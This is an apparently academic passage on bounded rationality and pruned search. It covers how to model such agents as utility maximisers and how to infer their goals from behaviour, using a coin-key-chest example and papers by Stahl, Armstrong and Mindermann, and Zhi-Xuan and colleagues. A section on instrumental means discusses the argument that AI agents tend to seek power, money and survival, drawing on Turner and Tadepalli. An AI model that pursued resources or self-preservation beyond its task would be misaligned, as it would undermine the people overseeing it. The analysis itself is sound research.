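Even a rule with low average regret is hard to defend if a change that takes few resources would remove the error. Suppose checking for a locked door subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff, and the agent searches a fourth step only if it finds one.

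| Rule | Utility in the 97 coin rooms | Utility in the 3 chest rooms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look three steps ahead | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Look four steps ahead | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.65 |
| Look four steps ahead only if there is a locked door | 0.99 | 5.49 | 1.125 |

The table accounts for the resources used by the check and the fourth step. The three-step rule was wasteful, because under the third rule the agent could have found all three chests and still scored higher. The three-step rule looks reasonable if it is compared only with searching four steps everywhere. The check works only because locked doors are rare. If every room had one, the agent would search a fourth step everywhere and average 0.64.

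Verified null-move pruning in chess, for example, looked worthwhile on David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's collection of forced mates. But such positions are much rarer in ordinary games, and one programmer found that the change made a program weaker.

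## Modelling the agent as a utility maximiser

Someone who knows how an agent searches can predict its choices by running the same search. This may take as much computation as the agent's own planning, so modellers often treat the agent as a utility maximiser with some limitation added. They hope one or two extra numbers will account for its mistakes.

The three-step planner from the key example is a good test of such models because we know exactly how it works. It assigns zero value to anything after its third step, so without the key it takes the coin, however much the chest is worth. If it already holds the key, it goes to the chest instead.

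### A maximiser that makes random errors

A common adjustment is to assume that the agent usually picks the best plan, sometimes picks another, and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Under the softmax rule, the probability of choosing plan x is

P(x) = e^(αU(x)) / [e^(αU(x₁)) + … + e^(αU(xₙ))]

where the sum covers all the plans and α is the agent's precision. At a precision of 0, the agent chooses at random. As the precision rises, it comes closer to always choosing the best plan. In the key example, where the plans are worth 6, 3 and 1, an agent with a precision of 1 chooses the key plan 94.7 per cent of the time, the replacement 4.7 per cent and the coin 0.6 per cent.

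*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) derives the rule from the difficulty of searching. An agent draws options at random until it finds an acceptable one, which takes 1/p draws on average if a share p of the options is acceptable. The measure of difficulty must depend only on p, rise as p falls, and add up when the agent searches in stages, so that narrowing eight options to four, then two, then one is as difficult in total as going straight from eight to one. Only a logarithm has these properties, so the difficulty is (1/α) ln(1/p), where α now sets the exchange rate between information and utility.

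The agent begins with a prior probability Q(x) of choosing each option and ends, after thinking, with a probability P(x). It chooses the final probabilities to maximise its expected utility minus the cost of moving away from the prior:

Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

The agent should raise an option's probability until a further increase would add as much to the information penalty as to utility. P(x) is then proportional to Q(x)e^(αU(x)), which is the softmax rule if all the priors are equal. In the key example with a precision of 1, always choosing the key plan has a utility of 6 and an information penalty of ln 3, or 1.10, for a net value of 4.90. The softmax rule has an average utility of 5.83 and a penalty of 0.87, for a net value of 4.96, so an agent penalised for precision does slightly better by tolerating a few errors.

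Ortega and colleagues also describe a procedure that produces these probabilities. The agent draws a plan at random and accepts it with probability e^(α(U − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the plan, it draws again. In the example, it always accepts the key plan, but accepts the replacement 5 per cent of the time and the coin 0.7 per cent of the time. The agent behaves like Simon's satisficer with a standard that varies at random.

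The softmax rule works well for an agent whose mistakes are random, but the three-step planner makes the same mistake every time. At a precision of 1, the rule gives a probability of about one in 10²² that the planner takes the coin ten times in a row. Lowering the precision raises the predicted share of coins to one third at most. A negative precision would raise it further, but only by modelling the agent as preferring worse plans. That model would also wrongly predict that the agent takes the coin when it holds the key.

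Changing the priors can make the model fit the agent's behaviour. If the key and replacement plans have a prior probability of zero, the agent always takes the coin. Ortega and colleagues allow for options that the agent never inspects, so this is a legitimate use of their theory. But the zeros alone then produce the result, and the modeller still has to find out which plans the agent leaves out.

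Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, offer a more flexible version for plans with several steps. Each point in the tree has its own precision, which they interpret as the number of samples the agent draws there before choosing the best one. The agent values a point by its best continuation when the precision is very high, and by the average continuation when it is zero.

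It seems natural to represent a depth limit by giving the planner a very high precision for three steps and a precision of zero on the fourth. Suppose that ten actions are available in front of the chest, that each costs 1, and that only one of them collects the 10. Their average value is then 0, so the key plan scores −3 and the model correctly predicts that the agent will take the coin. However, the average still rises with the value of the chest, so once the chest is worth more than 50, the model predicts that the agent will fetch the key, while the real planner still takes the coin.

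### A maximiser that discounts the future

Chess programs with little computing power often capture a piece now and miss a sacrifice that would win later. They seem to weight near outcomes more heavily than distant ones. Since most pruning removes distant outcomes, one could model a pruned search as a full search by an agent that discounts later gains and losses.

Suppose each further step multiplies gains and losses by a discount factor γ. The key plan is then worth

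−1 − γ − γ² + 9γ³

and the coin, which the agent can take immediately, is still worth 1. The coin is better when γ is below about 0.71. At 0.7, for example, the key plan is worth only 0.90. If the agent already holds the key, the chest is worth −1 − γ + 9γ², which beats the coin when γ is above 0.53. Any factor between 0.53 and 0.71 therefore reproduces both of the planner's choices, which is a considerable improvement on random errors.

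The model fails when the chest becomes more valuable. With a factor of 0.7, the agent would fetch the key for a chest worth 11, and with any factor in the range it would fetch the key for a chest worth 20. With a factor of 0.12, it would still take the coin even when the chest is worth 1,000, but that factor would also make the model wrongly predict that the agent takes the coin when it already holds the key.

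Other cuts are even harder to imitate. The beam search ranked by distance bought a replacement key at the door while the original lay nearby. Both plans reach the chest on the fourth step and using the original costs less, so no discount factor can make buying the replacement look better.

A utility function could instead give full weight to the next three steps and none to anything later. This fits the planner exactly, but it only restates the depth limit as a preference. The preference is also odd, because the chest is worth nothing to the agent from four steps away and its full value from three. By contrast, with a constant discount factor, the agent's ranking of two future rewards stays the same as both come closer.

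There is also a dispute about whether pruning should count as discounting. The argument in favour is that a program ignores whatever lies beyond its search, and that giving it more computing power makes it act with more concern for the future. The argument against is that a win in chess is worth the same after fifty moves as after five, and a program that misses the later win has not assigned it a lower value. A shortage of computation also does not force an agent to ignore the future, because the agent can make a rough estimate instead. For example, students who cannot foresee their careers in detail still put up with school for the sake of a later income.

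Which explanation is right may not matter for predicting a single choice, but it matters for predicting what would change that choice. The three-step planner will fetch the key if it has time to search a fourth step, or if someone points out the key plan and it checks the total. An agent that truly discounts at 0.7 has already considered the chest, so it will still take the coin.

### A maximiser with a smaller tree

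A third approach keeps the agent's goals and method of calculation but gives it a smaller problem. Hammond (2025) suggests in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* that bounded rationality is often better understood as bounded modelling, in which the agent maximises utility within a model that omits part of the real problem. Hammond also suggests that satisficing makes more sense as a way to choose which model to analyse than as a way to choose an action within that model.

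In a truncated tree, the modeller replaces everything after certain points with the agent's estimates of its expected utility there, which act much like an evaluation function. The agent then works backwards as usual. Hammond shows that the standard arguments for maximising expected utility still apply to such trees, with the estimates in place of the missing consequences.

The three-step planner fits this description. Its tree ends after the third step, and its estimate for every missing part is 0. The key plan has lost 3 by that point, so the agent would fetch the key only if its estimate for standing at the unlocked door, which should be 9, were above 4.

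As Hammond acknowledges, an agent can maximise within a truncated tree even if its estimates are not well founded. It can satisfy every consistency condition and still value the unlocked door at 0. Calling it a maximiser therefore describes how it combines its estimates, not how good they are.

Hammond also considers trees that may grow in ways the agent cannot foresee, which he calls enlivened trees. The agent allows for a probability η that something new will turn up at a certain point:

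value = (1 − η) × value if nothing new turns up + η × estimated value of the new possibilities

Suppose the original key is missing and the agent has never thought of replacements. It can gain 1 by taking the coin, or lose 1 by walking to the door to look for another way in. If it finds one, it expects to gain a further 6. If not, it loses 1 walking back and gains 1 from the coin, for a further gain of 0. Looking is therefore worth 6η − 1, where η is the probability of finding another way in, so the agent should look if η is above one third. It can act sensibly on the suspicion that it has missed an option without knowing what that option is.

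Economists also study limited consideration, in which a person maximises over only some of the available options. In Manzini and Mariotti's "rational shortlist" method, an example Hammond mentions, the person uses one criterion to discard options and then a second to choose among the rest. A filter on actions works in much the same way.

Limited consideration can be identified partly by how an agent's choice changes when it is offered an extra option that it doesn't choose. Suppose an agent examines only the two options it notices first. Offered the key plan and the coin, it examines both and chooses the key plan. If a shiny box that turns out to be empty is added, the agent examines the box and the coin, never examines the key plan, and takes the coin. An ordinary maximiser would not switch from the key plan to the coin because of an option it doesn't choose. The softmax rule with equal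 priors doesn't allow for this switch either. At a precision of 1, the odds of the key plan against the coin are e⁵, or about 148 to 1, whatever other options are available.

These models require the modeller to specify the smaller tree. *Goal-directedness*, an online post about explaining agents with imperfect reasoning, suggests starting with a chess player's search capacity, measured as the most positions it can calculate per move. This number doesn't determine which positions the player examines or how it values them. The post notes that a simple player might only compare numbers of pieces, while an ideal one would estimate the chance of winning. If the modeller can adjust the cuts and the estimates separately for every decision, a truncated tree can explain any choice.

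### Describing the search itself

For the three-step planner, a truncated tree and a description of the search give the same predictions. The predictions differ when the part of the tree that the agent examines depends on the time available or the order of the search, as it does for a satisficer. A modeller could draw a different truncated tree for each occasion, but stating the search order and the stopping rule would be simpler.

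Describing the search also makes it easier to predict how the planner will behave on different hardware. A faster processor might let it search a fourth step and fetch the key. No precision or discount factor fitted to its earlier choices would have predicted that change.

The disadvantage of modelling the search is that its description may be long and specific to one agent. For a person or a large neural network, modellers may not know the search in enough detail to describe it. A simple model with a few wrong assumptions can then predict the agent's actions better than a detailed procedure that the modeller had to guess.

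### Why a good fit proves little

The economist Dale Stahl would go further and drop the assumption that agents maximise. *Nearly-Optimal Dynamic Programming and Behavioral Rules* (Stahl, 2015) shows that this assumption places almost no restriction on behaviour. A behavioural rule gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each state. For every such rule, some set of rewards makes the rule a nearly optimal solution, in the softmax sense, to a planning problem.

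The proof works backwards from the behaviour. Let ρ(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Pick any positive number σ and any number c, and define the value of the action as

u(a, s) = σ ln ρ(a|s) + c

A softmax agent with these values and a precision of 1/σ behaves exactly as the rule prescribes. The remaining task is to find rewards that produce these values. Stahl takes the value of each action and subtracts the discounted value of what the agent can expect afterwards if it keeps following the rule:

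r(a, s) = u(a, s) − β × (expected value of u at the next state)

where β is the discount factor. What remains is the reward for the action itself. When the agent plans with these rewards, the values come out as u, and it follows the original rule.

Suppose an agent takes the coin nine times in ten, and otherwise picks up the key, after which it always goes on to the chest. With σ = 1 and c = 0, the value of taking the coin is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11, and the value of picking up the key is ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. The later steps towards the chest have a probability of 1, so their values and rewards are 0. An agent with these rewards is indifferent to the chest and dislikes picking up keys. The rewards reproduce the original agent's behaviour perfectly, even if that agent actually wants the chest and usually fails to search far enough.

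An agent that always does the same thing is even easier to model as a utility maximiser, because one can assign a reward of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. Stahl (2017), in *Dynamic programming and behavioral rules*, states that infinitely many planning problems fit any rule. In the example, σ could have been 2 or 20, with a correspondingly lower precision. McGregor and colleagues similarly show that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some goal and environment. But Stahl's construction also covers random behaviour, and it works even if the modeller cannot choose the environment or the discount factor.

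The only restriction left is that the agent must behave the same way whenever it is in the same state. If the state includes the date, this restriction disappears too, because no state occurs twice.

Stahl's earlier paper, *Boundedly-Rational vs. Optimization-Based Behavior* (2014), was partly a reply to the economists Ronald Harstad and Reinhard Selten, who had sharply distinguished boundedly rational from optimising behaviour. Stahl concluded that the distinction makes no substantive difference, since every well-defined rule can count as optimising. This is true of a fixed list of choices, but it seems less convincing when the payoffs or the computing time change, because an agent that dislikes keys will then respond differently from one that fails to see their use.

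Stahl advises judging models by how well they predict choices the modeller did not use to build them. This means fixing the payoffs in advance and fitting only a few numbers. The table applies this test to the three-step planner. The modeller knows that the chest is worth 10 in the original room and changes one thing at a time. For the agent that makes random errors, the table shows the most likely choice.

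| Model | Original room | Chest worth 1,000 | Key already in hand | Time for a fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, precision 1 | Key | Key | Chest | Key |
| Discount factor of 0.7 | Coin | Key | Chest | Coin |
| Tree cut after three steps, estimates of 0 | Coin | Coin | Chest | Key, after moving the cut |
| The planner's actual choice | Coin | Coin | Chest | Key |

A modeller who saw only the original room could not choose between the second and third models, but the other columns distinguish them. Rewards fitted to the original room by Stahl's method would not help, because they give no basis for predicting the agent's behaviour in a room it has never entered.

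Economists use utility to judge whether a policy makes people better off, so if they drop the assumption that people maximise it, they need another measure. Stahl suggests measuring what people would vote for. A person's willingness to pay for a change would be the tax at which they were equally likely to vote for or against it. This works as a forecast of votes, but a person who has not examined a policy's consequences may vote against something they would want, just as the three-step planner would vote for the coin.

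### Does pruning make an agent exploitable?

Some people expect capable agents to maximise utility however they search, because other agents would otherwise exploit them. The standard example is a person with circular preferences who would pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the original apple. The person ends up with the same apple and three pence less. On this view, a capable agent should avoid such certain losses, so it should satisfy the conditions under which expected utility represents its preferences.

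The argument has a gap even for agents with unlimited computing power. One of the conditions, that no gamble is infinitely better than another, has no known justification of this kind. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of some terrible outcome, and still pay it if the risk were a thousand times smaller. This looks excessive, but the payment removes a risk, so it is not a certain loss.

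A pruning agent can suffer guaranteed losses even if its preferences are not circular. For example, a dishonest lender could exploit the three-step planner that keeps paying to postpone a bill. The planner ranks the outcomes correctly, since it would rather pay the bill once than spend more than that on postponements and still owe it, but it fails to see that it is heading for the worse outcome.

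The pressure to correct such errors depends on the agent's environment. The lender can exploit the planner only if it knows about the three-step limit and can offer the postponements. Even a perfectly consistent agent would still be vulnerable to fraud, threats and people with better information, so the effort of making it consistent might do more good elsewhere. Company boards that vote by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even when every member's preferences are consistent. Many successful companies still use majority votes, presumably because nobody exploits these cycles much or because voting has other benefits.

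Full consistency also takes a great deal of computation. An agent that always acted as if it were maximising expected utility would in effect have solved every planning problem it might face, including those for which nobody knows a fast method. Competition might still push agents towards consistency in the situations they meet most often, especially where others try to exploit them. This weaker claim fits a pruning agent well. After losing money to the lender several times, the planner could learn never to postpone the same bill twice. It would then avoid the trap without searching further ahead, but it might still fall for a different four-step trap.

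Stahl's result creates a further problem for the argument. Even the person with the apple could count as a maximiser who wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Knowing that an agent maximises utility does not help predict any of its actions unless the modeller limits what it might want.

### Will it still acquire useful means?

Utility maximisers with very different goals often need the same things. An agent may need a key whether it wants a chest, a painting or a way out, and almost any goal is easier to reach with money and without being destroyed. Many predictions about advanced AI depend on this idea. Pruning seems to weaken these predictions, because acquiring such things is an instrumental step, and pruning often removes instrumental steps from the search.

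In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that the prediction does not depend on perfect maximising. They use a version of the video game Pac-Man simplified to three outcomes. The character can go left and be caught by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Being caught is the best outcome in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the character has to stay alive to reach its best outcome.

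Their argument requires the decision-maker to be retargetable, meaning that changing its goals redirects its choices. Suppose that each setting of the goals that leads it to choose the ghost can be turned, by swapping utilities, into n different settings that lead it to choose a fruit, and that no two ghost settings yield the same fruit setting. Then at least n times as many settings must lead to a fruit as to the ghost. A maximiser meets this condition with n = 2. Some much cruder decision-makers also favour the fruit, including one that picks an outcome at random. The result fails for what Turner and Tadepalli call a stubborn decision-maker, which picks the ghost whatever its goals are.

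Whether the three-step planner is retargetable or stubborn depends on the room. Suppose there are two chests behind the door, and the coin and the two chests are worth 10, 2 and 0 in some order. Taking the coin costs 1 and reaching either chest costs 4. A full planner takes the coin in the two orders where the coin is worth 10, and fetches the key in the other four. The three-step planner takes the coin in all six, because neither chest affects its scores. If the door were right beside the key, the chests would be three steps away, and the three-step planner would fetch the key in four of the six orders, as the full planner does.

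Pruning therefore weakens the prediction mainly for means whose benefits lie outside the part of the tree the agent examines. Within that part, even a limited planner tends to acquire what it needs. The counting argument also treats every order of the utilities as equally relevant, but real agents get their goals from training, evolution or a designer. An agent would want the key under four of the six orders, but this does not mean that a particular agent has a two-thirds chance of wanting it.

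Learned habits can make the prediction hold where search fails. An agent that has often needed keys may come to value them directly, which has the same effect as a bonus for keys in its evaluation function. Such habits can also lead an agent to collect more than a maximiser would. For example, the small language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes picked up a key that had no door to open. But habits form around things that have been useful before, so they are more likely to lead an agent to pursue money or keys than an unfamiliar switch.

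More computation can have the same effect. Turner and Tadepalli expect more powerful training methods to produce more retargetable agents. They discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with deadly traps and few rewards that was long difficult for AI systems. If a training method never finds the treasure, changing the treasure's value won't change the resulting agent. An agent trained by a better method that finds the treasure has a reason to stay alive and reach whichever rooms contain what it has learned to want.

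However, another online post, *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, considers an agent that wants to complete a task while using little computing power. Searching for a better strategy uses some of that power, so the agent may settle for a moderately good one and still count as maximising expected utility by its own beliefs. This would favour familiar strategies over elaborate plans to gather resources, at least when the familiar ones work well enough.

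More computing power is useful for almost any goal, but a limited agent may turn it down because its search stops before reaching the benefit. Suppose someone offers the three-step planner a memory upgrade for 1 that would let it search a fourth step. With the upgrade, it would find the key plan and end up with 5 instead of 1. But its present search covers only three steps, so the best sequence it can find that includes the upgrade is to buy it and then take the coin, for a total of 0, and it declines the offer. It would accept only if it had learned from experience that upgrades tend to improve its later results by more than they cost.

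## Inferring goals from the choices of an agent that prunes

Someone who sees only an agent's choices has to work out both what it wants and how it searches. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method, looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour roughly optimal. This can give badly wrong results for a pruning agent, which may pass up something it wants because its search never reached it.

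### Three readings of one choice

Suppose an agent in the key example takes the coin, and the observer knows it believes the chest is full. The agent may value the chest at less than 5, so that the key plan is worth less than the coin's 1. It may discount later gains and losses steeply; with a factor of 0.5 a step, the key plan is worth −0.625. Or it may want the chest but look only three steps ahead. Watching the agent in the same room a hundred times wouldn't show which explanation is right, because it would take the coin every time in all three cases.

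Changing the room does help. If the chest is worth 1,000, the agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values the key plan at

−1 − 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.125 × 999 ≈ 123

and fetches the key. The three-step planner still takes the coin, and so does an agent with no use for what is in the chest, however much of it there is.

The observer then resets the chest to 10 and gives the agent the key. The three-step planner now goes for the chest because it is within its limit. The agent that doesn't want the chest takes the coin, and so does the discounting agent, because the chest is worth only 0.75 to it.

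| Agent | Original room | Chest worth 1,000 | Key already in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no use for the chest | Coin | Coin | Coin |
| Discounts by 0.5 a step | Coin | Key | Coin |
| Looks three steps ahead | Coin | Coin | Chest |

Less extreme agents can still confuse the observer. An agent that values any chest at 4.5 would make the same choices as the three-step planner, because having the key saves it an action. The observer could tell them apart by raising the coin's reward to 4 while the agent holds the key, since only the three-step planner would still go for the chest. An agent with a discount factor of 0.12 would take the coin in all three rooms, just as an agent with no use for the chest would. To tell the two apart, the observer could hand over the key and raise the chest's reward to 1,000 at the same time.

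Arghal and colleagues note that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything and be able to design the environments, and the agent must maximise utility and behave consistently with its goal in every new environment. The three-step planner does not maximise utility, so the observer also needs to know which kinds of planning mistake to consider.

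### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without such knowledge the problem has no unique solution. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy π specifies an action for every state. The observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in rooms it has never entered. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if

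p(R) = π

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. An agent that follows π could therefore have any reward function. The table gives four explanations of the three-step planner.

| How it plans | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Looks three steps ahead and picks the highest total | The coin and the chest, at the lowest cost |
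| Looks three steps ahead and picks the lowest total | To avoid the coin and the chest, and to pay costs |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | To do whatever it in fact does |
| Follows a fixed policy and ignores its goals | Nothing |

All four explanations predict the same choice in every room, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart. Someone who wants to help the agent should point out the key plan if the first explanation is right, but keep the agent away from the chest if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which the helper's regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

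Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, barely helps to distinguish wanting the chest from wanting to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the table's first two explanations are almost equally simple, because they differ only by two changes of sign. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The last two explanations need only the policy and a few extra symbols, so they are about as short as possible.

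Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple rule for extracting goals from behaviour.

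This is the weakest part of the argument. A complicated explanation can be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour. The shortest description of the three-step planner is probably that it looks three steps ahead and picks the highest total. The other explanations would have to include this description and add to it, so a search that started with the shortest explanations would find the right one first. The same might be true of people, if their brains contain goals and a search process.

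Even then, a preference for simpler explanations would favour the right one only slightly. The standard way of weighting programs by length halves the probability for each extra bit. If the two changes of sign take five bits, the reversed explanation is 1/32 as likely as the right one. Physicists can at least test rival laws against new events, but these explanations always predict the same actions, so no further observation will make the reversed one less likely.

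Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals or planning that cannot be learned from observation. The tests in the key example relied on the normative assumption that the agent prefers higher totals to lower ones.

### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong proposes examining how the agent reaches its choices. The paper illustrates this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house that loses only if Bob holds both of the remaining tens, and she calls instead of folding. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. Or she might estimate it from Bob's confident behaviour and call if it is below one half, because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. She calls in both cases, but how she decides shows whether she wants the money or wants Bob.

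In the online post *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong suggests looking for people's goals in the brief judgments they make about a situation, such as that someone is being silly or that one outcome is better than another. An observer could read these judgments from the brain, infer them from regret and surprise, or rely on what people say when they have little reason to lie. Only reading the brain can distinguish two agents that behave identically in every situation.

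One reply is that Alice's other behaviour would soon reveal what she wants, for example how she responds to Bob's flirting or what she tells her closest friends. Armstrong answers in a follow-up, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, that this works only because we assume Alice is like other people. There could be an agent that wants Bob but always acts like someone who wants money. People share many assumptions about one another, for example that being drunk makes someone less rational. Armstrong therefore hopes to extract these assumptions and use them to infer anyone's goals.

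A commenter objected that learning how people infer goals is no easier than learning the goals themselves, since the theorem applies to both. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier but thought both were possible. People form partial models of a situation and label some outcomes as better than others, and an observer who looks inside the brain might be able to find these labels.

The commenter found this more specific but raised further problems. An AI that copied a person's models would also copy their mistakes about engineering. If it searched through more actions than the person could, it would also apply the models to strange cases where they might give bad answers. The observer would also have to decide which models represent the person's own preferences, because someone who imagines what a friend wants has a model of the friend's preferences in their brain too. Armstrong replied that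 a preference such as wanting to help a drowning person could count strongly in typical cases and less in unusual ones, and admitted that the brain-reading part was close to science fiction for now. The commenter still considered this the most promising approach to learning people's values.

The method is much easier to apply to a planning program, because a programmer can read the three-step planner's code and find its depth limit and the value it gives the chest. The programmer must still know what the parts of the program stand for, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge is an old and difficult problem.

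### Inferring goals from partial plans

Most research takes the other route and assumes a particular kind of planner. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

Suppose the observer thinks that the agent is equally likely to want the chest or to have no use for it, and that an agent that wants the chest has a 60 per cent chance of stopping its search too early to find the key plan. If the agent takes the coin, the probability that it wants the chest falls from 0.5 to

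0.6 / (0.6 + 1) = 0.375

An observer who assumes a full search with random errors, using the softmax rule with a precision of 1, would put it at about 0.006. Allowing for a limited search therefore keeps the observer from drawing too strong a conclusion from a missed reward.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, developed this idea for agents that make and revise partial plans. Their simulated agent works as follows:

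1. It draws a random search budget, which is the largest number of states it will examine before acting. In the main tests, the average was 38.
2. It searches with a randomised version of A*, which sometimes extends a plan other than the one with the lowest estimate.
3. When it reaches the goal or uses up its budget, it adopts the plan that leads to the state it selected last, which usually looks promising.
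4. It follows this plan until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. It then draws a new budget and searches again.

Unlike the three-step planner, this agent has a single goal and heads for whatever seems closest to that goal, even if its search has not found a complete route there.

The observer keeps a collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every action, it gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted what happened and less to the others. It extends a hypothetical plan only when that plan runs out, so it never solves the whole problem for every goal. It can also replace unlikely hypotheses with copies of likelier ones, bring back goals it has dropped, and revise a plan from the point where its predictions went wrong. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the hypotheses with that goal, divided by the total weight of all hypotheses.

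Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of problem. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger to one of three places. In Doors, Keys and Gems, an agent wants one of three gems in a maze with single-use keys. Alanqary and colleagues later used a similar maze. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, a hacker intends to carry out one of 20 sets of attacks.

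They compared it with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assume that the agent knows the value of every action but makes random errors. The ordinary version worked out these values from randomly sampled states. The other had an unfair advantage because it could concentrate on the states the test agents would visit. A third method assumed that an agent can always reach its goal, and that the longer a route is compared with the best one, the less likely the agent is to take it. The table shows how often each method ranked the right goal first after seeing three quarters of an inefficient agent's actions.

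| Problem | Partial plans | Random errors | Random errors, test states known | Longer routes less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67% | 92% | 79% | 100% |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 70% | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| Block Words | 97% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| Intrusion Detection | 80% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

The partial-plan method was much better than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on every problem except Taxi, the smallest. The method that penalises longer routes was the most accurate on all four problems, but it has to find a new best route to every goal after each action. On Intrusion Detection, this took an average of 330 seconds per action, compared with 27 for the partial-plan method.

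These figures are weak evidence about failed plans, because in most of the problems an agent cannot get permanently stuck. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two worked examples of failure in the maze. In one, the agent walks past two keys it will need, uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, and then gets stuck. The partial-plan method correctly infers that it wanted the blue gem. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the red gem, even with the test states known. The method that penalises longer routes rates all three gems as equally likely, because the agent can no longer reach any of them. In the other example, that method infers that the agent wanted the yellow gem, the only one it can still reach.

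These examples show that the partial-plan method can account for failure, but they don't show how often it does. The method also needed its procedure for reviving goals and revising plans to get these results, and the accuracy tests left that procedure out. In a small pilot study, people judged the agent's goal in ten mazes, including six with inefficient or failed plans. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with the partial-plan method's inferences and at 0.51 with those from inverse reinforcement learning.

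The method also depends on knowing how the agent estimates its distance from the goal. In one Block Words test, the agent used a detailed estimate. An observer that assumed the same estimate ranked the right goal first 77 per cent of the time, but one that assumed the agent merely counted the unfinished parts of the goal did so 33 per cent of the time. The method still identified the goals of five human volunteers 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in Block Words, although nobody knew exactly how the volunteers planned.

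### Inferring how far the agent searches

An observer can also try to infer the agent's search budget. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) begins with an example much like the coin and the chest. An agent goes to an orange star when both an orange and a blue star are easy to find. When the orange star is harder to find but no further away, the agent goes to the blue one. The softmax rule cannot explain this change because it depends only on each plan's value, not on how hard the plan is to find. An observer who recognises that the agent's search is limited could give it a hint about which way to start.

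Their method infers the rewards and the budget together. It requires an anytime algorithm, one that can stop after any step and still recommend an action. To see what an agent would do with each budget from 1 to 20, the observer runs the search once for 20 steps and notes the recommended action after each step.

Jacob and colleagues first tried this on five simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with a different reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next actions, compared with 20 per cent for a model with random errors. The remaining mistakes seemed to come entirely from wrong estimates of the rewards. So the observer could learn how far an agent searched and still be wrong about its goals, even though the agents planned exactly as the method assumed.

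They also applied the method to human chess games, assuming that every player wanted to win and used Monte Carlo tree search. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. This suggests that the budget measures something real, but letting it vary hardly improved predictions. The method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves when it grouped players by strength, compared with 43.6 per cent for a model that gave everyone the same budget.

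More recent work lets an observer consider a wider range of goals and mistakes. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces the fixed list of goals with short computer programs, which can also specify the order of subgoals, and assumes a robot planner with limits on both its choice of tasks and its movements. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer which objects an agent tends to overlook, using simulated drivers in scenarios from real traffic. Overlooking objects is closer to filtering actions than to a depth limit, because an agent that never notices the key would take the coin however far ahead it could search.

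### Choosing situations that reveal the search

What an observer can learn also depends on the situations it sees the agent in. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on how well past behaviour can predict an agent in a new environment, even when the agent acts on an internal model of the world. An observer that can choose the situations may therefore want to pick those that reveal the most about the agent.

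Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, calculate which environments are informative. Their simulated agents perform the clicking task from the experiments on human planning, looking one, two or three steps ahead and remembering only the last few payoffs they revealed. The observer knows the payoffs and tries to infer how many steps ahead the agent looks. For each possible tree of routes, the researchers simulate many agents and measure how much their clicks would reduce the observer's uncertainty.

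The observer could not learn how far the agents looked from a tree two steps deep, so the probability it assigned to the right answer stayed at one third. That probability rose to an average of 0.62 with five steps and 0.64 with six. The five-step tree was better in a separate test because it separated all three kinds of agent, while two of them behaved almost identically in the six-step tree. The best tree also depended on the agent's memory and on whether the observer wanted to keep the number of clicks low.

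In all these methods, the observer has to assume something about the planner.

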